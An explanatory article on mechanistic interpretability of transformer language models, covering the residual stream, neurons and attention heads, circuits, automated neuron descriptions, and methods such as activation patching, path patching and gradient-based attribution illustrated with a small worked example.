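# Circuits of neurons and attention heads in language models, explained by their effects on the next token

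## How a transformer's parts produce the next token

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It produces text by predicting one token, appending it and predicting again. Almost every large language model in use is a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer's main parts are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which compute on the information present at a single token. Training adjusts the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, until its predictions are good. Nobody programs the parts individually, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one does. This research is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its main goals is to find circuits, which are small sets of heads, neurons and connections that account for a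 particular behaviour of the model.

### From a prompt to a prediction

After the prompt "The secretaries near the cars", the next word should be "have" rather than "has" because the subject is plural. Changing "secretaries" to "secretary" should change the answer to "has". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of sentences like these in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The pairs are useful examples because the word that determines the verb's form is not the last word of the prompt.

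*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains to newcomers how a model gets from text to prediction. The model first splits the prompt into tokens (suppose each of its five words is one token). Each token in the model's vocabulary has its own row in a large table, the embedding matrix, and the model looks up the rows for these five tokens. Each row is a vector of $d$ numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use often, $d$ is 768. In the 32-layer model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, it is 4,096.

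The five vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a group of attention heads followed by an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which is where the neurons are. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at each position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each candidate token a score, its logit. For a candidate $v$ with column $u_v$, and a final vector $h_L$, the logit and the probability are

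$$z_v = u_v \cdot h_L, \qquad p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}.$$

Every position gets its own set of logits, but only those at the last position, the one holding "cars", determine what follows the prompt.

When we divide the probability of "have" by the probability of "has", the sum over the vocabulary cancels, leaving $e^{z_{\text{have}} - z_{\text{has}}}$. A logit difference of 2 therefore means that "have" is about 7.4 times as likely as "has", regardless of the other tokens' logits. This is one reason researchers usually measure an effect by the logit difference between two candidates instead of by a raw probability.

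### The residual stream

Nothing in the stack overwrites the vector at a position. Each block takes the current vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back in:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Unrolling this from the first layer to the last, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do in their survey of the field, gives

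$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big).$$

This running vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2021), introduced the picture of it as a shared channel that does no processing itself and through which all the parts communicate.

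Because the logits are a linear function of the sum $h_L$, the logit difference between "have" and "has" splits into one term for the embedding and one for each part that added something at the last position. A part can also act by changing what later parts do, and measuring that takes an intervention. The linear relationship ignores layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block uses it and again before the unembedding. Both the survey and the Anthropic paper leave it out of their equations, because on a fixed input it roughly multiplies the stream by a single number, and the rest can be folded into neighbouring weights.

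If the model had no layers, it would predict the next token from the embedding term alone. Such a model sees only the current token, so it can learn at most which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack" followed by "Obama". This would not help the model choose the verb after "The secretary near the cars", which should be singular even though the last word is plural.

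### Neurons

An MLP block is a bank of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions in the models that Elhage and colleagues had in mind. In the original design a neuron has a read vector $r$ and a write vector $w$. It takes the dot product of the stream $x$ with $r$, adds a constant $b$, passes the result through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, and adds that multiple of $w$ to the stream:

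$$a = \sigma(r \cdot x + b), \qquad \Delta = a\,w.$$

A common choice of $\sigma$ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number $a$ is the neuron's activation. Both vectors are fixed after training and only $a$ varies from token to token, so a neuron can change the stream only along one line.

Some earlier work used "neurons" to mean the coordinates of the MLP block's output rather than the activations inside the block. The nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which gives individual activations a special status. The coordinates of the stream lack this status because one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behavior. When Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement, circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates.

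Most current models use a gated neuron, usually the kind called SwiGLU, which has two read vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write its contribution as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(t) = \frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Swish is a smoothed ReLU. It returns nearly $t$ when $t$ is large and positive, and a small negative number, never below about −0.28, when $t$ is negative. The gate therefore sets how far the neuron is open, and the second dot product can have either sign. If the gate product is 3 and the other is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds its write vector in reverse. If the gate product is −3 and the other is −2, the activation is about +0.28, and the neuron adds a small positive multiple of its write vector.

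Gerstner and Schütze studied a neuron in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B whose write vector points towards the token "again". In 67.7% of cases its gate was open and its second product was negative, so the neuron lowered the score of "again", usually before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Both products were negative in 17.3% of cases, and the strongest of these occurred where "again" was a plausible next token, for example after "once". The texts with the largest positive activations came from cases where both products were positive, and the researchers found no obvious pattern in them, so anyone who collected only those texts would have missed the neuron's other behaviour.

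### Attention heads

A head does two jobs: it chooses which positions to read from, and it decides what to bring back. With $x_t$ for the stream at position $t$, the head's output there is

$$\Delta_t = W_O W_V \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, x_s, \qquad A_{t,s} = \mathrm{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

An attention head computes a query, $W_Q x_t$, from the current position and a key, $W_K x_s$, from every position up to and including the current one. The better a position's key matches the query, the more attention weight that position gets. These weights form the attention pattern, and the half of the head that produces them is called the QK half. In the other half, OV, $W_V$ selects what to read from the attended positions, and $W_O$ determines how it enters the residual stream at the current position. A head works in a small space, often 64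 or 128 dimensions, so it moves only a small part of the information at the positions it reads.

A head's attention weights at each position must add up to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. When it finds no match, it often puts its weight on the first token, which in many models is a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, and reads almost nothing from it.

The two halves are separate enough that one can record all the attention patterns in one run, hold them fixed in a second, and study the OV half alone. Elhage and colleagues found that this separation causes errors in models with a single attention layer and no neurons. Suppose a head attends from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep", and makes "mind" and "bay" more likely as next tokens, because "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" are common phrases. The QK half sets the attention using only "keep" and the current word, while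 the OV half sets how attending to "keep" affects each possible next word, whatever the current word is. Since neither half combines all three words, the head must also make "bay" more likely after "keep in" and "mind" more likely after "keep at". Heads in these models regularly made mistakes of this sort.

### Only heads carry information between positions

An MLP block runs separately at each position, using the same weights. As *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, only the heads read the stream at other positions, and they read only the current position and earlier ones. So in the example, what happens at the position of "cars" can depend on whether the subject was "secretary" or "secretaries" only if a head brought that information over.

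A head can change the information it moves only in limited ways. Once its attention pattern is fixed, its output is a linear function of what it reads, whereas a neuron can apply a threshold or respond to a combination of inputs that mean little separately. A model could get the verb right if neurons at the second position write that the subject is plural, a head carries this to the last position, and neurons there use it to make "have" more likely. Experiments would have to show whether a given model does it this way, but any route it uses must pass through a head.

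### How parts connect, and what a circuit is

A later part can use an earlier part's work because both deal with the same vector. Since the stream is a sum, a neuron's dot product with it is a sum as well:

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot h_0 + \sum_{c} r \cdot \Delta_c,$$

where $c$ runs over all the parts that have already written at that position. If an earlier neuron has activation $a$ and write vector $w$, its share is $a\,(r \cdot w)$. When $r$ and $w$ are at right angles, nothing passes between the two neurons. When they point the same way, the earlier neuron helps to activate the later one, and when they point in opposite directions it suppresses it. The two can be many layers apart, because whatever one part adds stays in the stream until another cancels it. Heads offer three places to connect: an earlier write can change the query or the keys, and so where the head attends, or it can change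 the value, and so what the head moves.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) scored every possible connection using only the weights, counting 630 million in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in the open model Pythia-6.9B. Between 70 and 89% of head-to-head pairs were either much more or much less aligned than random directions would be. These scores show which connections the weights permit, but only some of those connections will matter on any one prompt.

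*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual definition of a circuit. It treats the model as a graph, with parts as nodes and an edge wherever one part's output can contribute to another's input. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes can be whole MLP blocks, attention heads or single neurons. Arora and colleagues also count the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, which makes sense because it may do something useful at one and nothing at the other. "Responsible" here means causally responsible, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes the interventions that test a circuit in its definition. A circuit can cover a whole dataset of similar prompts or only one prompt, and Barez and colleagues treat these as two separate lines of research.

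### Superposition, learned features and the return to neurons

For several years, most researchers avoided using single neurons as nodes because a neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. If so, neurons are poor units to study, so researchers trained second models to find better ones. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations at one place in a network as a sum of a few directions drawn from a much larger dictionary, and a transcoder does something similar for the computation of an MLP block. These directions, here called learned features, are often easier to label than neurons. But the rebuilt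 activations never quite match the originals, so a circuit made of learned features partly describes the second model rather than the original network. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still only a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to represent each concept separately.

In 2026 several groups returned to using neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora and colleagues explained nearly all of the MLPs' part in subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with about 200 neurons, no more units than they needed when they used learned features. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal et al. (2026)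 studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. When they zeroed all but the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations in those blocks, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%.

That measurement covered one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep on each token fell with size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. So even if single neurons are good units, a large model may have a very large number of them to explain.

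## Why neurons and heads need a joint explanation

To find out what a neuron does, researchers usually collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what they have in common. People can do this for a few dozen neurons, but GPT-2 XL has 307,200. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to describe all of them and to help score the descriptions.

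### Explaining, simulating and scoring

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes, describes the procedure in three steps. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and picked the 20 that most activated a given neuron. GPT-4 received these passages with the activation at each token and wrote a short description of what the neuron fires on. A second copy of GPT-4 then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a description that predicts them perfectly gets 1 and a useless one gets about 0.

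Most descriptions scored poorly. The average in layer 10 was 0.147, and a score of 0.718 would have put a neuron ahead of roughly 98.5% of the others. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but said most of these neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply for larger models. These results are from 2023, and more recent methods describe many single neurons well.

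The team also had a stricter score, which uses an intervention:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\text{guess}}(x),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{JSD}(m_{\text{mean}}(x),\, m(x))\big]}.$$

$m(x)$ is the model's normal next-token probabilities on text $x$. $m_{\text{guess}}$ is the probabilities when the guessed activations replace the neuron's real ones, and $m_{\text{mean}}$ is the probabilities when the neuron's average activation replaces them. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is 1 if the model predicts exactly as before with the guessed activations, and 0 if the guesses do no better than the average. Computing this score took a lot of compute, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. Even the stricter score evaluates only a description of when the neuron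 fires. It gives more weight to the activations that matter for the output, but the description need not say how they affect it.

### The neuron that fires on full stops

OpenAI listed, as one of the method's limits, that it explains a neuron only as a function of the input text. It gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or it might advance a count of sentences.

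Suppose a model contained one neuron of each kind, in the same layer and with the same read vector. Their activations would be identical on every text, so the explanation "fires on full stops" would score perfectly for both. The capital-letter neuron's write vector raises the logits of capitalised tokens, so it changes the prediction at the full stop. The counting neuron may not affect that prediction. Its output stays in the residual stream at that position until a head at a later position attends to the full stops and reads what the neuron wrote there. Without the capital-letter neuron, the model might start sentences in lower case, and without the counting neuron it might write five sentences when the user had asked for three.

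Looking at more text would never distinguish the two, because they differ only in what happens after they fire. To tell them apart, researchers have to either examine the write vectors and whatever reads them, or run an intervention. OpenAI said its eventual goal was to automatically explain whole circuits in which neurons and attention heads work together.

### What heads bring to a neuron

Only attention heads move information between positions, so if a neuron responds to anything beyond the current token and its position, that information must have come through a head, either directly or through earlier neurons. A description such as "fires in British texts" may be correct, but it doesn't explain how the information that the text is British reaches a neuron at the word "the".

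In one case the answer is known in some detail. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 small, where six of the twelve heads spread their attention widely and pay little regard to which tokens they attend to. Normally the attention a head gives one token depends on all the others, because the weights must add up to one. With the attention spread over so many tokens, though, the sum used for this normalisation changes fairly little from text to text, and Gibson could take its value from a single calibration text. What these heads jointly add to the input of neuron $j$ then simplifies to

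$$\sum_i \mathrm{pos}_i \; c_j(x_i),$$

where $\mathrm{pos}_i$ is the weight the heads give to position $i$, and $c_j(x_i)$ is a fixed score for the token there, computed from the model's weights. The neuron receives, in effect, a weighted average of scores over the preceding text.

Gibson held the current token fixed at "the", halfway through the longest text the model can take, so that differences in a neuron's input had to come from the heads. Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest-scoring tokens include "London", "favour", "colour" and "Labour", and its lowest-scoring tokens include "mom", "favor", "color" and "Texas". Using the same calculation, Gibson found hundreds of neurons that respond to some property of the surrounding text, including some that never fired on the calibration text. The approximation is less accurate for texts with an unusual share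 of common function words, such as computer code, because some of the six heads favour those words.

To see how typical this is in a larger model, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found the passages on which each neuron was most strongly active, positively or negatively, and estimated how much of the activation came from each preceding token. The estimate for token $i$ is

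$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_i},$$

the token's embedding $x_i$ times the rate at which the neuron's activation $a$ changes with it. Only in the first three layers did the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation. In the rest of the model's 32 layers they accounted for less and less of it.

This measurement leaves out the BOS token, which received most of the attribution in later layers, because the researchers suspected that this attribution reflects heads attending to it by default. Two other choices would tend to make the measurement understate how much neurons depend on distant text. Each passage was at most 128 tokens long, so dependence on anything further back could not show up. The method also treats each head's attention pattern as fixed, so it counts the tokens whose content a head moved but not those that influenced where the head attended.

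### Where a neuron's effect appears

For each position in 100 documents, Arora and colleagues then estimated how much every neuron, at that position or earlier, contributed to the logit of the token that actually came next. In the first layer, the neuron with the largest contribution was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time, even excluding the BOS token. The share was lower in later layers, whose neurons have fewer heads after them.

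Each of those first-layer neurons depended on at least one later head for its effect on the prediction. A common shortcut, multiplying the neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix, misses such effects because it shows only which tokens the neuron would raise or lower at its own position. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that the shortcut captures a part's direct effect on the output but misses its effects through later layers. This shortcut and lists of top-activating passages both rely on the assumption that the position where a neuron fires is enough to explain it, which Arora and colleagues call "locality bias".

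Together, the two measurements suggest that it is difficult to describe neurons one at a time from local evidence. The nearby text explains a neuron's input best in the early layers, where the nearby prediction is least informative about its output.

### A head's output depends on what reads it

Heads have a similar problem, because the vector a head retrieves has no effect until another part of the model uses it. That part can be the unembedding matrix, as with the head that raised the logits of "mind" and "bay" after "keep". We can describe such a head fairly completely on its own, because its effect is the change in logits.

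Gibson's six heads are harder to describe alone. They do average over the preceding text, but that description would be just as accurate if no neuron used the average. One neuron uses it to detect whether the spelling is British, and others use the same heads to detect other properties of the text. The heads affect the next token only through those neurons, so a full account of the heads has to include the neurons, and a full account of neuron 704 has to include the heads.

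### Observing a neuron and intervening on it

Researchers can test a neuron's description by observation, checking whether the neuron fires when the description implies it should, or by intervention, changing the neuron's activation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied both tests to GPT-4's descriptions, starting with 300 neurons chosen at random from those that had scored at least 0.8.

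The descriptions did poorly even on the observational test. On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a description activated the neuron, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description. A neuron described as firing on days of the week did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence, and did fire in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores missed such errors because the researchers computed them on five passages with top activations and five random ones. For example, if a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the description is wrong about half of what it covers. It can still get a perfect score, because five random passages will almost never contain "2001".

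For the intervention, the researchers needed tasks that the model always got right and that depended on the concept in the description. In their illustration, the prompt is "The year after 2023 is", and they replace a neuron's activation with its value on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. The actual tasks included verb tenses, unit conversion and the capitals of countries, and the researchers replaced the activations of whole groups of neurons that had similar descriptions. Neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, except that those whose descriptions mentioned numbers did somewhat better.

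Observation can still be useful. Huang and colleagues also ranked neurons directly by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences, and this worked far better than using GPT-4's descriptions. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked this way accounted for 80% of the effect. So part of the failure came from the descriptions' wording and accuracy. Another part is harder to fix with better wording, because the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the behaviour. They also suggest that neurons with the same description may have different functions. For example, a "numerical values" neuron in the first layer may detect a number, while one in a middle layer may compare two.

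Observation did worse in a more recent comparison. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 2 7B that matter for a particular language. Zeroing the neurons that an activation-based method had picked out for Vietnamese barely changed accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test, from 37.2% to 38.3%. When they instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on the output, accuracy fell to 22.3%. These neurons were hardly specific to Vietnamese, though, because English accuracy also fell, from 45.8% to 35.2%. For Chinese, zeroing the neurons chosen by estimated effect hurt accuracy on the Chinese test less than zeroing random neurons did. Estimated effects therefore also need to be checked by intervention.

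### Does a joint explanation cost too much?

Describing each part separately at least gives a manageable list. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and 144 heads, but Wang counted 630 million possible connections in it, about 17,000 per part. If understanding a neuron requires understanding everything it reads from and writes to, the work may never end.

A circuit needs only the connections that matter for one behaviour, and these can involve a manageable number of neurons, such as the roughly 200 that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. This answers the objection for single behaviours but doesn't explain the whole model. A real full-stop neuron might both promote capital letters and help count sentences, and someone who studied only the capital-letter circuit would miss its role in counting. An advantage of separate descriptions is that researchers can write them once, for every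 neuron, without first choosing a behaviour.

A unit's description can also include its effect on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions based on the passages that most activate a unit with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. For 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the passage-based descriptions correctly indicated which sentences would activate the neuron more in 85.6% of cases, against 71.2% for the token-based ones. The token-based descriptions were better for recognising text that the model had written with the neuron turned up. Descriptions that drew on both sources generally did best. For example, one unit in the study fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which together suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding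 war" that neither fact would have suggested alone.

The researchers judged the input and output descriptions to be similar for 41 of 100 learned features whose descriptions had passed both tests. For units like these, knowing what activates them gives a fair idea of what they promote. A description of both input and output still leaves out which heads supplied the input and which later parts of the model used the output, but it can help a researcher decide where to look. Despite their criticism, Huang and colleagues accept that GPT-4's descriptions can be useful for exploring hypotheses about what a model computes. For example, searching the descriptions for "full stops" would find both the capital-letter neuron and the sentence counter, and researchers could then run experiments on the two.

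## How an effect on the next token is traced

Researchers can measure the effect of a head or neuron on the next token in several ways, and these can give different answers even for a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, one attention head, one later neuron and no normalisation. The stream at the last position starts at (0, 0), and the head adds (2, 0) to it. The neuron takes the dot product of the stream with (1, 0), adds a bias of −1, applies a ReLU, and adds the result times (0.5, −0.5) to the stream. The logit difference between two candidate tokens is the dot product of the final stream with (1, −1).

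With the head's output in the stream, the neuron's input is 2 − 1 = 1, so its activation is 1 and it adds (0.5, −0.5). The final stream is (2.5, −0.5) and the logit difference is 3. If the head wrote $(x, 0)$ instead, the logit difference would be

$$m(x) = x + \max(0,\; x-1).$$

The first term is the head's direct effect on the logits, and the second is its indirect effect through the neuron. At $x=2$, the direct effect is 2, the indirect effect is 1 and the total effect is 3.

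### Projecting an output onto the logits

Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of a part's output $\Delta_c$ with the logit-difference direction:

$$D_c = (u_v - u_{v'})\cdot \Delta_c,$$

where $u_v$ and $u_{v'}$ are the unembedding columns of the two candidates. It gives 2 for the head and 1 for the neuron. These add up to the full logit difference. But the head gets no credit for activating the neuron, and the method can miss a part altogether. If the head wrote (2, 2), its direct effect would be 0. The neuron would still activate, and the resulting logit difference of 1 would depend entirely on the head.

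The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole stream after some layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U^\top\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big),$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced it in *interpreting GPT* in 2020. It shows what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. In the small model, the logit difference would be 2 just after the head and 3 after the neuron.

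The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer uses the same directions as the last one, and its top tokens can be meaningless when that is false. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the logit lens useful but often brittle, and corrects it by training a separate linear map (with a constant term) for each layer. Both lenses show which prediction one can read from the residual stream, but not which parts of the model put it there.

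### Removing or replacing an activation

To find a total effect, researchers change a part's activation, let the rest of the model recompute and see how the output changes. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write this as

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = m(x) - m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z')\big),$$

where $m$ is the measured output on prompt $x$, $z$ is the part's activation and $z'$ is its replacement. IE stands for indirect effect, a term from causal statistics for how much of the input's influence on the output passes through $z$. It covers every route from $z$ to the output, so it corresponds to what is here called the part's total effect.

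If we set the head's output to zero, the neuron also stops activating and the logit difference drops from 3 to 0, so the head's total effect is 3. If we zero the neuron instead, the difference drops to 2, so its effect is 1.

These numbers depend on the replacement value. Suppose the head writes (1, 0) on some other prompt. If we use that value instead of zero, the logit difference falls only to 1, and the head's effect is 2. Both results are valid, but the first compares the head's output with no output, while the second compares its outputs on two prompts.

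The part may also never take the value zero normally, in which case setting it to zero gives later parts an input unlike anything in training. An average over many prompts is less extreme, but it may not match any real prompt either. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, argue that with either replacement, a circuit search may find a way the damaged model compensates instead of the mechanism it normally uses. They prefer values from a second prompt that calls for a different answer.

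Activation patching replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another run. A standard test case is indirect object identification. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". If we change the second "John" to "Mary", it should predict "John". The prompts are otherwise identical, so a part of the model that only detects that the text is English, or that a name should come next, will have nearly the same activation on both, and swapping that activation will have little effect on the prediction.

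The second prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that if the second prompt contains a random name instead, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

Patching can go in either direction. With $x$ for the original prompt and $x'$ for the other one, the two effects of a part $c$ are

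$$N_c = m(x) - m(x;\, c \leftarrow x'), \qquad S_c = m(x';\, c \leftarrow x) - m(x').$$

$N_c$, called noising, measures how much of the behaviour disappears when only this part takes its value from the other prompt. $S_c$, called denoising, measures how much of the behaviour returns when only this part takes its original value. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, noising one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, noising one removes the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. An experiment in only one direction can therefore miss a part that matters.

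### Self-repair

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In outline, some heads detect that "John" has already appeared. Other heads carry this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of the name mover heads so that they attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output, which raises its logit.

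When the researchers ablated the name movers, some later heads that had contributed little began to copy the name. The researchers called these heads backup name movers. McGrath and colleagues later found the same kind of compensation between whole layers and named it the Hydra effect.

Self-repair can reduce a head's measured effect, as the small model shows. Suppose a second head sits between the first head and the neuron. It normally writes nothing, but it writes (1.5, 0) when the first head's output is missing. Ablating the first head now leaves a logit difference of $m(1.5) = 2$, so the first head's effect appears to be 1 instead of 3, even though its role in the normal run has not changed.

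Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measured this in GPT-2's circuit. Under ordinary noising, the backup name movers scored 0.74 and the primary ones 0.14, so ranking heads by these scores would have put them in the wrong order. To correct this, the researchers hold some later parts at their normal values while they patch an earlier one, so those parts cannot compensate. They rarely know in advance which parts are backups, so they average over many choices of which parts to hold. The primary name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

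Holding later parts fixed can also hide real effects. In the small model, holding the backup head fixed gives the correct total of 3, but holding the neuron fixed as well lowers the score to 2, which is only the direct effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this technique to search for circuits, holding all the eligible later heads fixed made the results worse in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to the task but less faithful.

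It isn't clear why models learn backups. GPT-2 may have learned them because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off some connections and so would penalise a model for relying on a single head.

### Following one path

Ablation gives the head's total effect but doesn't show how much of it goes through the neuron. Path patching measures that share by changing what one later part receives from an earlier part, while leaving the earlier part's other paths unchanged. In the small model, we recompute the neuron as if the head had written nothing, but keep the head's output in the stream. The neuron no longer activates and the logit difference drops from 3 to 2, so the path through the neuron has an effect of 1. If we instead remove only the direct path, the neuron still receives its usual input and adds 1, so the logit difference drops from 3 to 1 and the direct effect is 2.

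The two effects add up here because the last step is linear. They may not add up when two paths meet at a later nonlinear part. For example, if a neuron fires only when it gets input from both paths, removing either path stops it from firing, so each seems responsible for the whole effect.

GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP blocks, and a path can go through or around each one, which gives about 17 million paths at a single position even without counting attention heads separately. Researchers usually patch an edge between two parts, which changes every path that shares the edge. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method by Brunello and colleagues that isolates a single path from the embedding to the logits.

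Even edges take a long time to test one at a time. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, so it has about 620 million pairs of neurons in different layers. At a thousand runs per second, patching the edge between every pair on one prompt would take about a week.

### Estimating effects from gradients

A gradient gives an estimate for every part at once. The first-order estimate, called attribution patching, is

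$$\hat{E}_c = (a_c - a'_c)\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c},$$

where $a_c$ is the part's activation, $a'_c$ is its value at the baseline (zero, or its value on another prompt), and the derivative says how fast the output changes as the activation changes. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, does the same for connections by multiplying the change in one part's output by the gradient at another part's input. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass through the model, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains, however many edges there are.

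The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to the baseline. In the small model, $m(x)$ has slope 2 at $x=2$, because the neuron is on. With a baseline of zero, the head's score is $2 \times 2 = 4$, which is more than the whole logit difference. At $x=0$ the neuron is off and the slope is 1, so taking the gradient there gives a score of 2. The true total effect is 3.

Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from the baseline to the actual activation:

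$$\mathrm{IG}_c = (a_c - a'_c)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\bigg|_{a'_c + \alpha (a_c - a'_c)} d\alpha .$$

The slope is 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and 2 as it goes from 1 to 2. The average slope is 1.5, so the head's score is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. In practice, one estimates the average from a few points along the route. Five evenly spaced points ending at the actual activation would give a score of 3.2.

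This formula varies one part's activation directly, which takes a separate set of passes for each layer. EAP-IG-inputs, a version that needs less computation, moves the model's input embeddings from the second prompt to the original, averages each part's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the part's total change. Arora and colleagues note that this is only an approximation when a part changes by uneven amounts from step to step.

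### Relevance patching

*RelP*, short for relevance patching, changes how the gradient passes through the nonlinear operations. The formula is the same as for attribution patching, except that the gradient comes from a replacement model $\tilde m$, which gives the same output on the current prompt but treats some quantities as constants:

$$\mathrm{RelP}_c = (a_c-a'_c)\cdot\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial a_c}.$$

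Arora and colleagues used this with gated neurons. Swish multiplies its input $t$ by a factor $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the replacement model holds that factor fixed. At $t \approx -1.28$ Swish outputs about −0.28, but its curve is flat there, so gradient times input is zero. With the factor fixed, gradient times input equals the output. The replacement model also treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant.

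A gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both depend on the residual stream, and an ordinary gradient counts their product twice. If the quantities are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but their scores (each value times its gradient) are $3\times2$ and $2\times3$, which total 12. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such product. With this rule, the scores at any one layer add up to the output, and a single backward pass computes them.

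*RelP* (2025) compared its method with attribution patching in eight models on the indirect-object task. RelP agreed more closely with exact activation patching than attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and the outputs of MLP blocks.

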